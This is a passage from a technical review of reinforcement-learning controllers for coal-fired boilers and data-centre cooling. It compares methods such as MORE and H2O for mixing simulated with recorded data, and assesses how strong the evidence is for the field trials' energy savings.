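A power station can't try out untested controllers as freely as Puffer did. A bad setting on a boiler can damage equipment or shut the unit down, so a controller has to learn from stored records before anyone acts on its output. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe such a system in *DeepThermal*, which they installed at four coal-fired power stations in China. They suspected that the available records were too few to learn better settings from, so they trained a simulator on those records and used it to generate more data. Most of the design deals with deciding how far to trust the simulated data.

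### The boiler and its records

A coal-fired unit grinds coal to powder, blows it into a furnace with air through 20 to 48 openings, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Human operators still make many of the adjustments. The aim is to raise combustion efficiency, roughly the share of the coal's energy that ends up in the steam, which is already 90% to 94% in most modern units. Zhan and colleagues estimate that even a 0.5% improvement in a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

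The controller's state is 100 to 170 numbers condensed from the readings of more than 800 sensors, and its 30 to 50 actions are condensed from about 100 control variables. One to two years of operation, sampled every 20 to 30 seconds, gave one to two million samples. The reward gives 80% of its weight to efficiency and 20% to reducing nitrogen oxides, which are air pollutants. Breaking a limit on load, pressure or temperature adds to a separate safety penalty, and the controller must maximise reward while keeping the expected total penalty below a fixed threshold.

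The finished controller only recommends settings, and the operators make the changes. A screen in the control room shows each current setting above the recommended one and marks medium differences in yellow and large ones in red. Operators can refuse a bad recommendation, which makes them a safety check, but Zhan and colleagues don't describe using these refusals as training data.

Zhan and colleagues left out older records because the equipment had since worn or been changed, which is dynamics shift. For the same reason, they planned to collect new records and fine-tune the controller every few months. This seems more likely to help than daily retraining did on Puffer, since wear changes how a boiler responds to a setting. New records would also cover the settings that the controller recommends. But Zhan and colleagues do not report comparing a retrained controller with an old one, so the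 benefit is a reasonable guess.

### A simulator learned from the records

The simulator is a neural network with three parts, for grinding, burning and steam. Each part passes its result to the next, following the order of the physical process. The network learns to predict the next ten samples, about three to five minutes ahead, from the last 20.

Zhan and colleagues compared their simulator's prediction errors with those of four standard forecasting methods, and the simulator had the lowest errors on both measures. One column in the results is probably mislabelled. Its values are labelled as root-mean-square errors, but for four of the five methods they are smaller than the mean absolute errors on the same data, which is mathematically impossible. The values would make sense as mean squared errors, and the ranking would stay the same.

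A low error on plant records is also a weak test of a simulator meant for training, as Luo and colleagues found at the cooling plants. Boiler operators habitually choose similar settings, so their records rarely show the effects of other settings. Training depends on the simulator predicting those effects, which average error on the records barely measures.

### How MORE filters the simulated samples

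The learning algorithm, *MORE* (model-based offline reinforcement learning with restrictive exploration), starts each simulation from a recorded state. The current controller picks an action, the simulator predicts the next state, reward and safety cost, and the process repeats for $H$ steps. Each simulated sample then goes through two checks.

**Sensitivity.** MORE adds small random disturbances to the state and action, runs the simulator on each disturbed copy, and calculates the variance $u$ of the changes in its output. If small input changes alter the prediction a lot, the simulator probably hasn't learned a stable pattern there, and MORE discards the sample. The cut-off is a percentile of $u$ over the real records. At the 70th percentile, for example, MORE keeps a simulated sample if its prediction is steadier than those for the most sensitive 30% of real samples.

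**Distance from the records.** A second network, a variational autoencoder, learns what combinations of state and action the records contain. It gives each surviving sample a score $p$, an approximate log-density that is high for combinations like many recorded ones and low for strange ones. MORE leaves the reward $r$ alone if $p$ is above a threshold $l_p$, again a percentile over the real records. Below the threshold, it shrinks the reward to

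$$\hat r = \frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,(l_p - p)},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the severity. The formula needs positive rewards, because dividing a negative reward would make a strange sample look better.

The numbers below are invented, except $\kappa = 5$, which Zhan and colleagues used in their benchmark tests. The sensitivity cut-off is 0.5, the density threshold is −3, and the simulator predicts a reward of 10 for all four samples.

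| Simulated sample | Sensitivity $u$ | Log-density $p$ | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to many records | 0.2 | −2.5 | 10 |
| Slightly unusual | 0.3 | −3.2 | 10 / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 5 |
| Very unusual | 0.3 | −5.0 | 10 / (1 + 5 × 2) = 0.91 |
| Unstable prediction | 0.9 | any | discarded |

The penalty applies only to the immediate reward, so a single penalty has little effect on total future value. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a steady reward of 10 per step, that value is 1,000, and one very unusual step lowers it to about 991. The controller may still choose such a step if the simulator predicts slightly higher rewards afterwards, but the penalties add up if it keeps taking unusual steps.

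Before using simulated samples, MORE trains its networks on real data alone, which Zhan and colleagues found made later training more stable. It then trains on the real and simulated samples together. MORE learns two value functions for reward and uses the lower estimate, so that it is less likely to overrate untried actions. A third network estimates future safety costs, which are multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the value during training. The weight rises while the expected cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

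The share of simulated data is set indirectly, by the number $H$ of simulated samples generated from each recorded one and by the sensitivity check. In the benchmark tests, $H$ was 1 or 5, so the share could be at most one half or five sixths. The sensitivity check lowers the share further, especially where the simulator is least steady.

### Gains of half a point, without a control

Zhan and colleagues tested the system in short sessions, mostly 60 to 90 minutes long, in which operators followed its recommendations. At the Nanning station, efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 percentage points at loads of 270, 290 and 310 megawatts, respectively. Three tests at the Langfang station in July 2020 gave slightly larger gains, of 0.51 to 0.65 points. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, nitrogen oxides fell by about 8%, and the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7°C to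 128.1°C. The efficiency gain is physically plausible because cooler exhaust carries away less heat.

These are all before-and-after comparisons, without a separate period of normal operation as a control. The coal or the weather may have changed during the hour, and operators who know they are in a test may watch the boiler more closely. Each published gain is also the largest rise over the starting value. Because efficiency readings fluctuate, the highest of many will usually be above the first even if the controller does nothing. Finding gains in all six cases is therefore weaker evidence that the controller helps than it seems.

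Switching the recommendations on and off in random order over several weeks, at similar loads, would have given a much better estimate of their effect. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later paper with the same lead author, reports 2,000 hours of tests, far more than DeepThermal had. But even a perfect trial of DeepThermal would have measured only the effect of the whole system. To find out whether the simulated data helped, Zhan and colleagues would also have needed to test a controller trained on plant records alone, and they report no such test at the power stations.

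### Benchmarks with more and less trust in the simulator

The evidence on mixing comes from simulated robots. D4RL, a public benchmark, supplies recorded data from a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Its "medium" datasets come from a single half-trained controller, while its "mixed" datasets hold everything a controller tried while learning, so they are more varied. Zhan and colleagues compared MORE with MBPO, which uses simulated samples without penalty, with MOPO, which subtracts from the reward where the simulator's predictions are uncertain, and with several methods that learn only from the records.

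| Dataset | Best records-only method | MBPO | MOPO | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 5,370 | 3,234 | 4,972 | **5,970** |
| Hopper, medium | **1,752** | 140 | 892 | 1,264 |
| Walker, medium | **3,733** | 583 | 817 | 3,649 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 5,419 | 5,593 | **6,313** | 5,790 |
| Hopper, mixed | 689 | 1,601 | **2,177** | 2,100 |
| Walker, mixed | 1,161 | 1,019 | 1,791 | **1,947** |

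MORE beat MBPO on all six datasets, which is good evidence that some caution about simulated data helps, but it had the highest score on only two. On the medium data for the hopper and walker, the best method used no simulated samples, and MBPO scored extremely poorly. Simulated samples were much more useful on the mixed data, where even MBPO beat every records-only method for the half-cheetah and hopper. This makes sense, because a simulator trained on more varied records can learn the effects of more actions.

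Experiments with the two thresholds on the half-cheetah also suggest that the right amount of filtering depends on how good the simulator is. The looser sensitivity cut-off (the 70th percentile) worked better with mixed data, and the stricter one (the 40th) worked better with medium data. Likewise, the best density threshold was the 10th percentile for mixed data and the 40th for medium data.

In the benchmarks, Zhan and colleagues searched over twelve combinations of settings, made up of two sensitivity cut-offs, three density thresholds and two values of $H$. A researcher can run all twelve resulting controllers in the robot's true environment and keep the best, but an engineer can't do that on a boiler and would have to guess the settings or rely on the simulator, whose accuracy is in doubt.

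### Failures that the records lack

If a coal mill jams and the plant records contain no earlier jam, the simulator has no examples of how the boiler responds and will probably extrapolate from normal operation. Zhan and colleagues name sparse data as one of the two main causes of simulator error. They add that a network can still predict well in sparse regions if the pattern is simple, so they don't discard every unfamiliar sample. The boiler's response to a jam is unlikely to follow such a simple pattern.

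The sensitivity check might miss the error, because a smooth network's predictions can be stable but wrong. A network that ignores the actions would look unusually reliable, since disturbing the action wouldn't change its prediction.

The density check would probably catch it and shrink the reward. That helps keep the controller from steering the boiler into unfamiliar states, but a mill can jam whatever the controller does. When one does, the controller needs to know which response is best, and the penalty makes the responses harder to tell apart. If two responses have simulated rewards of 10 and 4 and are both as unfamiliar as the third sample in the table, their rewards become 0.91 and 0.36. MORE also doesn't adjust the simulated safety costs, so if the simulator misses a dangerous rise in pressure, the safety estimate will miss it too.

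Memento could favour rare samples on Puffer because they came from real events. A simulator learned from records can fill gaps between recorded situations, but the records provide little basis for simulating failures they don't include. Engineers need a model with built-in physics, like those in some data-centre studies, to simulate such failures.

### H2O: weighting samples by the simulator's error

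MORE treats unfamiliar predictions as suspect, but they may be correct. Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022) try to measure the simulator's error more directly in *When to Trust Your Simulator*. Their method, *H2O*, starts with an existing but imperfect simulator and a fixed set of real records. The controller trains on both at once and keeps generating new simulated samples as it improves.

H2O trains two classifiers to tell real samples from simulated ones. One of them receives the state, action and next state. The other receives only the state and action. Together they give an importance weight for each simulated outcome:

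$$w = \frac{P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)} = \frac{p(\text{real}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a,s')} \cdot \frac{p(\text{sim}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{real}\mid s,a)}.$$

Suppose the first classifier gives a simulated sample a 20% chance of being real, and the second gives its state and action a 50% chance. The weight is (0.2/0.8) × (0.5/0.5) = 0.25, so the sample counts for a quarter because its outcome looks wrong. If the second classifier also gives 20%, the weight is (0.2/0.8) × (0.8/0.2) = 1, and the sample counts in full because its situation is rare in the records but its outcome looks right. The second factor thus separates input shift from dynamics shift, which MORE's density score can't do.

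H2O multiplies each simulated sample's squared value error by this weight. It also pushes down the value function where the simulator seems inaccurate and pulls it up on real data. Niu and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, this second step amounts to subtracting

$$\beta\,\frac{\omega - d_{\text{real}}}{d_{\text{real}} + d_{\text{sim}}}$$

from the value target for each state and action. Here $\beta$ is a fixed scale, $\omega$ is that pair's share of the total estimated simulator error, and $d_{\text{real}}$ and $d_{\text{sim}}$ are its frequencies in the two datasets. Where real data are plentiful and the error is small, the result is negative and the value goes up. For a failure that the records lack, $d_{\text{real}}$ is zero, and any estimated error at all produces a penalty. The estimate itself is doubtful there, since neither classifier has a real failure to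 learn from. H2O therefore handles rare situations better than MORE only where the records contain at least a few of them.

Niu and colleagues tested H2O with the half-cheetah, using the standard version as the "real" robot and altered versions as the faulty simulator. H2O had the highest score in six of nine tests. They also removed its parts one at a time in a test where the simulator's gravity was twice the real value:

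| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Simulator only | 4,513 |
| Real records only | 5,774 |
| Both, plain mixing | 5,290 |
| Both, with the value penalty only | 4,721 |
| Both, with importance weights only | 6,501 |
| Both, full H2O | 6,813 |

Plain mixing did worse than using the real records alone, but mixing with importance weights did better. The poor result from plain mixing supports the warning from Hemo and colleagues about badly wrong simulators, though it may partly reflect the records-only method's defences against overrated actions, which plain mixing lacked. This difference doesn't affect the improvement from the weights, which was measured between versions of the same algorithm.

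### Later versions and rivals

H2O has had mixed results in later tests. Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *H2O+*, found that H2O averaged 2,738 on the two-legged walker across seven faulty simulators, while two methods that used only the real records scored 3,261 and 3,390. Adding simulated data had made the controller worse, even with the weighting. They attributed this partly to excessive caution. *H2O+* drops the value penalty, keeps the importance weights, and steadies its targets with a second value function learned only from real records. It averaged 3,596 on the walker, 6% above the better records-only method.

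Removing the importance weights from H2O+ cut its score in the double-gravity test from 6,861 to 5,579, which confirms that the weights matter. But even without them, H2O+ scored higher than the records-only method it builds on, which scored 5,207. Whether plain mixing helps or hurts in this test therefore depends on which records-only method is used.

Results vary even more in tests on real two-wheeled balancing robots. In the original study, H2O kept its robot upright, while a controller trained only on recorded data crashed after 12 seconds. The H2O+ study used a 12-kilogram robot on a carpet and about 90 seconds of real data. The robot fell within 3 seconds under H2O but balanced for more than 30 under H2O+. In a third study, by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), H2O kept the robot balanced for about 15 seconds. The robots and datasets differed, and in the last two studies each team was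 comparing H2O with its own newer method, so it may have tuned H2O less carefully.

Chen and colleagues' method, *State Revisit and Re-explore*, restarts H2O's simulator from states in the real records, as MORE already did. Errors build up over a long simulation, so restarting keeps the samples closer to reality. In a test with faulty friction, restarting from randomly chosen recorded states produced most of the gain, raising the score from 5,928 to 7,098. Adding a network that learned when to restart raised it to 7,315.

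*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) extends H2O to several simulators that differ in accuracy and cost. The method trains three controllers in parallel and picks the simulator expected to give the most information, per unit of cost, about which controller is best. On the half-cheetah benchmark, it did better than using only the cheapest or only the most accurate simulator. Its theoretical guarantee rests on the assumption that the best simulator is identical to the real system, and no boiler model meets that condition.

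Other recent methods are meant to waste fewer simulated samples. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the simulator's error separately for each cluster of similar situations and filters by cluster. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) repairs samples instead of discarding them. One model estimates which action would have produced the same next state in the real system, another corrects the reward, and a third checks whether the repaired sample fits the real dynamics better than the original. All of these models need real data from similar situations, so they would probably fail for a jammed mill too.

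Hemo and colleagues take the most cautious approach and use simulated data only to reduce chance variation. A small set of records might, by chance, contain unusually many easy hours. Their method runs the simulator from the same states and actions, compares the result with the simulator's average over a much larger sample, and subtracts the part that seems due to luck. The simulator's errors cancel out on average. In a test estimating values for a simulated humanoid, plain mixing was more accurate with very few real samples, but this method became more accurate at about 2,000.

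The method would be difficult to use on a boiler because it has to reset the simulator to the exact real state, and parts of a boiler are too hot for sensors. It also weights each simulated state and action by how often it occurs in reality compared with the simulator, so a simulated failure that is missing from the plant records gets a weight near zero. This avoids the simulator's bias but loses the simulated failures, which are one of the main reasons to use a simulator.

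Theory suggests that some such sacrifice is hard to avoid. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* that data from a system with even slightly different dynamics do not, in general, reduce the amount of real data needed unless the learner has prior information about the size of the difference. With that information, their algorithm needs less real data than learning from the real system alone. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) aims to relax another common assumption, that the two systems either match exactly or differ by a clear margin. If a boiler failure has never occurred, engineers can't use the plant's own records to measure how wrong the simulator is about it. They would have to get that information elsewhere, for example from physical calculations or from failures at similar plants.

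## Data-centre and building cooling: live records, simulated outliers and operators

Operators at the coal-fired stations made every change themselves, but operators of several cooling plants have let a learned controller change the settings directly. Four teams have worked on this task with different sources of training data. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day on data from the plant. The social-media company Meta used a physics simulator to add conditions that had not yet occurred in its data centres. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from a team led by Xianyuan Zhan, who also led the DeepThermal work, relied on stored records and a physical constraint on the model. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, proposed simulating each action before it reaches the plant and letting experts overrule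 it.

### Choosing settings with ten networks

Luo and colleagues had no simulator good enough to train in, so their controller had to learn from the plants while running them. It uses an *ensemble* of ten neural networks with the same layout, each starting from different random weights and receiving the training data in a different order. Each network takes the 50 sensor readings and 12 proposed settings and makes 25 predictions. One is the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, and the other 24 are the highest or lowest values that readings with set limits will reach in that time. The networks' predictions should differ more where there is less similar training data, so the controller uses their standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty.

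The training targets are measured outcomes, not the networks' own estimates of later value. This stops errors from spreading backward through the targets, as they can in offline reinforcement learning. However, the controller looks only 15 minutes ahead, which is too short for deciding how many chillers to run. A chiller must not be switched on and off more than once in two hours, so turning one off is safe only if the others can meet the cooling demand for that long. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules for this decision.

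For the other settings, the controller generates up to 100,000 combinations every five minutes, most of them close to the current settings. All of them respect the fixed limits on actions. For each restricted reading with an upper limit $u$, it keeps only the combinations that satisfy

$$\mu_c + \sigma_c \le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the ensemble's average prediction and $\sigma_c$ its standard deviation. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 45°F. A combination with a prediction of 44.5 ± 0.3 passes, and one with 44.5 ± 0.8 fails because its cautious prediction is 45.3.

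Let $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ be the mean and standard deviation of the predicted power. The controller normally picks the remaining combination with the lowest $\mu_E + \sigma_E$, which penalises uncertainty. In a random 5% of steps, it explores by drawing a combination at random, with better odds for those with a low $\mu_E - \sigma_E$, so that more uncertain combinations are favoured.

For example, the predicted power might be 500 ± 5 kilowatts for setting A and 495 ± 20 for setting B. The controller normally chooses A, because the top of A's range is lower (505, against 515 for B). When it explores, it favours B, because the bottom of B's range is lower (475, against 495 for A). The result is added to the next day's training data. This rule produces about 14 experiments a day.

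The filter can make a wrong prediction look safe if all ten networks ignore a setting, because their predictions of its effect will agree and the standard deviation will be low. This was a practical concern because the early versions did ignore the settings.

### Why the old records taught little about actions

Luo and colleagues wrote a few dozen tests, based on engineers' knowledge and patterns in the records, to check whether a network had learned the effects of actions. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a cooling load of around 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts of heat), but less at 800 tons. To test this, they changed only the number of chillers in a recorded sample and compared the predicted change in power with the expected one. The average score across all the tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

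Luo and colleagues improved the networks' test results by giving them less information. They cut the 176 available sensor readings to 50 and split each network into parts with their own inputs. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but they accepted that because the networks responded more realistically to changes in the settings.

The networks still couldn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, although these pumps consume a lot of power. Luo and colleagues solved this by training only on data from the new controller's own operation, even though the old controller's records were about ten times as large.

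They explain that the old rules tied the settings too closely to the conditions. If the rules always started a second pump at high load, the records would show high energy use with two pumps, but not how much came from the second pump and how much from the load. More records under the same rules wouldn't separate the two effects. The new controller's experiments separate them by sometimes changing the pump settings while the load stays the same.

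In *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in simulated buildings. They varied the quality of their datasets by adding random noise to the actions, and found that offline learning needed some sub-optimal actions in the records.

Both datasets at the cooling plants were real, which complicates the choice of data mixture. Weighting every record equally would have given the old records about 90% of the total weight. Luo and colleagues report no test of an intermediate weight, so a small share of old records might still have been useful, perhaps for weather in which the new controller had not yet operated.

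### Drifting sensors and daily retraining

Live data also have to reflect changes in the plant. In one case, a chiller's internal thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The 45°F limit applied to the pipe, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the water in the pipe measured 43°F, colder than necessary. The reinforcement-learning controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which still met the limit.

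This correction saves energy until a technician recalibrates the sensors. A setting of 47°F then produces water at 47°F, which is over the limit. One day after the recalibration, only about 3% of a month's data would reflect the new readings, so daily retraining might take weeks to unlearn the offset, unless the networks can infer it from the two thermometers. Cleaning a fouled heat exchanger creates a similar problem. Discarding old data sooner would help the controller adapt, but a month of operation gives only about 10,000 samples, and this would leave fewer for learning everything else.

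Luo and colleagues don't report how quickly the controller recovered from such jumps. Its savings grew during one of the trials, for which they offer three possible reasons: more training data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. On Puffer, where an old copy of the predictor ran alongside the new one, daily retraining brought little benefit. The cooling plants had no such copy for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from retraining.

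### Alternating the controllers by day

The evidence for the whole system is much better than for DeepThermal. For three months at each site, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the old rules and the learned controller. They dropped the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

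The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept the restricted readings within their limits about as often as the old rules did. Slow changes such as fouling or the end of summer affected both controllers almost equally, so they can't easily explain these savings.

The savings might be larger at an average plant, because engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials to prepare the sites for the new controller. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the learned controller saved less in hot weather and at high loads, probably because the machines were then running near capacity and left it few choices. Its savings over a whole summer might therefore be lower, and the trials provide little evidence of how it would perform in a severe heat wave.

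The results also don't show which parts of the design mattered. Luo and colleagues didn't test versions without the ensemble, the exploration or the daily retraining, because each version would have needed a long run under varied weather. The main evidence for exploration is the failure to learn from the old records.

### Stored records with a physical constraint

Zhan's team did learn from an existing controller's records. Its system cools two server rooms that run a large Chinese video-sharing site. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which pass warm air over pipes of cold water. The controller sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit, up to 22 settings per room. The records were sampled every five minutes and covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000).

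These records came from *PID controllers*, standard regulators that adjust a unit according to a measurement's current error, its accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Some fans stayed at almost the same speed for long periods, so the records had gaps like those at DeepMind and Trane's plants. The team dealt with this partly by building knowledge of the room into its model, a graph neural network that passes information only along chosen links. These links connect nearby sensors to each other and each sensor to the cooling units that affect it, so the network doesn't have to learn from limited data which units affect which sensors.

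The team also used a constraint called *time-reversal symmetry*. The model first compresses the state and action into two shorter lists of numbers, $z_s$ and $z_a$. A forward network $f$ predicts how $z_s$ will change over the next step. A reverse network $g$ starts from the later state and predicts the change back to the earlier one. Training penalises any mismatch:

$$\ell_{\text{sym}} = \big\lVert f(z_s,z_a) + g\big(z_s+f(z_s,z_a),\,z_a\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

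If $f$ predicts a rise of 0.4 in some quantity, $g$ should predict a change of −0.4 from the new state. If $g$ predicts −0.1 instead, the two changes sum to 0.3 and the penalty is 0.09.

The constraint is weaker than its name suggests. It only requires two descriptions of the same step to agree, and doesn't require that heat could flow back from a cold room to a hot server, which doesn't happen. Requiring agreement is useful because two networks that have merely memorised the records will probably disagree in unfamiliar situations.

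The team also uses this penalty to train the controller, which has to choose actions with a high estimated value, stay close to the recorded actions, and avoid actions for which $f$ and $g$ disagree. DeepThermal applied similar checks to simulated samples. Here, the value function takes the model's compressed description of the room as its input, and the model generates no additional training data.

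The reward also discourages overheating before it happens. Each sensor in the cold aisle, where air enters the servers, adds a penalty proportional to $\ln(1+e^{T-\rho})$, where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ is the limit. This expression is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it. Before sending an action to the plant, the system averages it with the previous four to prevent abrupt changes. As a result, if the controller suddenly increases cooling, only a fifth of the increase takes effect in the first five minutes.

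### What 2,000 hours showed

The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 without a temperature violation. For each unit of energy the servers used, the air-cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy than under the PID controllers.

The upper end of that range is less certain. The savings of 20% and 21% compare runs in late October and November with a baseline from a single day in May. Some of the difference could be seasonal, for example if the water reaching the units was colder. However, the team found that when its controller took over in each room in the autumn, the ratio fell noticeably while the server load, water temperature and upstream pump speed stayed about the same, which supports a real saving.

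The learned controller also did better in a longer comparison. It ran four units in one room for 14 days, followed by 14 days of PID control, and had a lower energy ratio at every server load. Alternating the two controllers daily would have been a better test, but two weeks of varied loads are much more convincing than the hour-long boiler sessions.

The team couldn't test less cautious methods in the commercial server rooms, so it built a *testbed*, a small experimental server room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. The controller there set only the target temperature of the air entering the unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a cold-aisle limit of 22°C instead of the commercial rooms' 25°C.

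The six controllers used for comparison included a PID controller, model-predictive control and several reinforcement-learning methods. Two of the learning methods, CCA and CQL, used little energy but let the cold aisle become too warm. The team reports that its controller was the most efficient at all three loads and never exceeded the temperature limit. Removing the symmetry constraint reduced efficiency at both low and high load. Each result comes from a single six-hour run, so small differences could be due to chance, but removing the constraint still directly tests one part of the design on real equipment.

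The experiments varied the servers' workload, including one episode in which the load on a rack dropped sharply and then rose again. The learned controller adjusted its fan and valve, while a neighbouring PID-controlled unit kept its fan speed constant and barely moved its valve. The results show that the learned controller can handle changing demand. The team didn't deliberately stop a fan, jam a valve or give the controller a false sensor reading, so the experiments don't show whether it can handle equipment failures.

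The plant records alone were evidently enough to improve on the PID controllers, whereas Luo and colleagues eventually discarded their records. One possible reason is that the PID controllers responded separately to temperatures around the room, which would have produced more varied combinations of settings than fixed rules did. The graph and the penalty for departing from the recorded actions also reduced how much the controller had to extrapolate. No study has tried both methods on the same records, so it is unclear how much each difference mattered.

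### Simulated weather at Meta

Most of Meta's existing data centres cool their servers with outdoor air, adding a water mist when the air is too hot or dry. The learned controller that Meta described in 2024 sets how much air the supply fans deliver. More air uses more fan energy and can require more water, but too little lets hot air from the servers recirculate.

Training works as follows:

1. Take a recorded state, with its weather, server load and indoor temperatures.
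2. Try different airflow settings in the simulator, which predicts the next state and the reward for each.
3. Collect the states and settings that gave the best rewards.
4. Use these pairs to update the neural network that controls the airflow, and repeat.

In this loop, the simulator starts from live records and computes the outcomes. Meta also adds simulated conditions that its data centres haven't experienced, but doesn't report what share of the conditions is simulated. Because the simulator uses equations for heat and airflow, along with the building's dimensions, materials and equipment, it should extrapolate better than DeepThermal's learned simulator.

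The simulator can still mislead the controller, because step 3 favours any setting that a simulator error makes look good. For example, if the simulator underestimated how much hot air recirculates when the fans run slowly, the loop would keep selecting airflow settings that are too low, and adding more simulated weather would repeat the mistake in more conditions.

In a pilot that began in 2021 at one data-centre region, the controller cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. If fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, as Zhan's team assumes, a 20% saving needs about 7% less airflow. Meta compared the new airflow settings with those of its existing control system, but doesn't describe alternating periods like those at DeepMind and Trane's plants. It also doesn't report how much the simulated conditions contributed compared with the recorded ones.

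### Does simulation make the controller safer in a storm?

Meta says that training on simulated conditions makes the controller more reliable during outlier events. The closest thing to a test of this claim is an earlier Meta study of the simulator (2022). Meta's engineers recreated a Texas winter storm from February 2021, when the outdoor temperature stayed below freezing for 10 days and fell to −2°F. They gave the simulator the conditions at midnight on 7 February, then the outdoor conditions, server load, target temperature and airflow for the next 15 days. It predicted the temperature of the air entering the server hall with an average error of 0.5°F.

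This is encouraging, but the temperature was fairly easy to predict. The existing control system held it close to the target, and the simulator received the target as an input. Even a rule that always predicted the target temperature might have done well. On 24 randomly chosen dates in 2021 the average error was 1.3°F, so by this measure the temperature was easier to predict during the storm than in ordinary weather.

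The simulator also followed the command that mixed cold outdoor air with warm air from the servers. This command was harder to match because it ranged from 15% to 100%, but Meta gives no error figure for it. The simulator used the recorded airflow, so the storm test doesn't show what would have happened with a different one. It also doesn't test the misting system in extreme heat, when mistakes about water and airflow may matter more.

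Most importantly, the learned controller wasn't running in this test. Testing Meta's claim would require comparing a controller trained with simulated outliers to one trained without them, in an extreme event that neither saw during training. Meta has published no such comparison. The claim is plausible because the simulator's equations can describe conditions missing from the records, but the evidence so far supports only the simulator.

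Meta has nevertheless extended the method to its air-cooled data centres, according to a company article (Meta, 2026). The article repeats the 20% and 4% savings from the pilot but gives no results from the other sites.

Most of Meta's newest data centres for AI use liquid cooling, which carries heat from the chips in a closed loop of water and glycol. A controller for that equipment would need different actions and a different simulator. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Implementations for Sustainable Operation* describes learned controllers for liquid cooling, tested in a simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States.

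### Checking actions before the plant receives them

A controller that has learned something wrong can still be safe if another system catches the bad action in time. Zhang and colleagues' platform, DCVerse, does this with a *digital twin*, a simulator that engineers keep matched to a particular plant by updating it with live measurements.

Several controllers, trained in the twin with different algorithms, each propose an action. The twin predicts the result of each proposal. If an action would break a safety limit, the system replaces it with the nearest allowed action:

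$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}} \lVert a'-a\rVert_2,$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of safe actions. For instance, if the controller proposes a fan speed of 40% and the twin finds that the servers need at least 55%, the system uses 55%. The nearest safe action isn't always a good one, because a combination of a faster fan and colder water might be cheaper. The system therefore compares the candidates again and selects the best.

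An expert can then approve the action, change it, or switch to a more conservative controller. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording these decisions to improve the checks or train later controllers. The recorded interventions would then be human corrections of the kind used in data mixtures. Their paper only proposes this and reports no test with experts.

The energy savings also come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues trained and evaluated the controllers in a twin of a real data centre's cooling system, although the abstract mentions case studies on the real system. A controller that adjusted only the air-cooling equipment used 3.08% less energy than a standard set of rules, and one that also adjusted the chilled-water temperature used 4.09% less. Both kept the air entering the servers within the required temperature and humidity ranges throughout the simulation.

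After calibration, the twin's predictions of total cooling power differed from the plant's measurements by an average of 1.86%, almost half the larger saving. The error may matter less than its size suggests, because some of it would affect the old and new controllers equally and cancel out. But a learned controller can find settings where the twin underestimates power use, and testing the controller in the same twin it was trained in would count that error as a saving.

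The safety check has the same limitation because it uses the same twin. If the twin doesn't model a blocked pipe, the controller may learn an action that fails when a pipe blocks, and the check will then pass that action. Live updates should help with gradual changes such as fouling, because engineers can adjust the twin's efficiency figures to match the plant. They are less likely to help in the first minutes of a new kind of failure. A check based on a separate model, or on simple limits that don't depend on predictions, would be more likely to catch a mistake the controller learned in the twin.

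Luo and colleagues used several safeguards of that simpler kind. The plant's own control system checked every action and could modify it. If a restricted reading went too far beyond its limit, or if the filter left no permissible action, the old rules took over automatically. Staff at either company could also switch the learned controller off, and Trane had to switch it back on by hand. These measures don't require anyone to predict what will go wrong, although some act only after a problem has appeared.

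Engineers also regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with those of the old rules. When they found that overly strict limits had blocked a sensible action, they worked with Trane to relax those limits. These corrections changed what the controller was allowed to do, but Luo and colleagues didn't use them as training examples. Cooling therefore provides good examples of human supervision but no test of human feedback as training data.

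### Why the savings cannot be ranked

The four sets of results look easy to compare because each comes as a percentage, but the percentages measure different things.

| Controller | Saving | Energy counted | Compared with | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind and Trane | 9% and 13% | whole chiller plant | tuned rules | two plants |
| Meta's pilot | 20% | supply fans | existing control system | one data-centre region |
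| Zhan's team | 14–21% | air-cooling units, relative to server energy | PID controllers | two server rooms |
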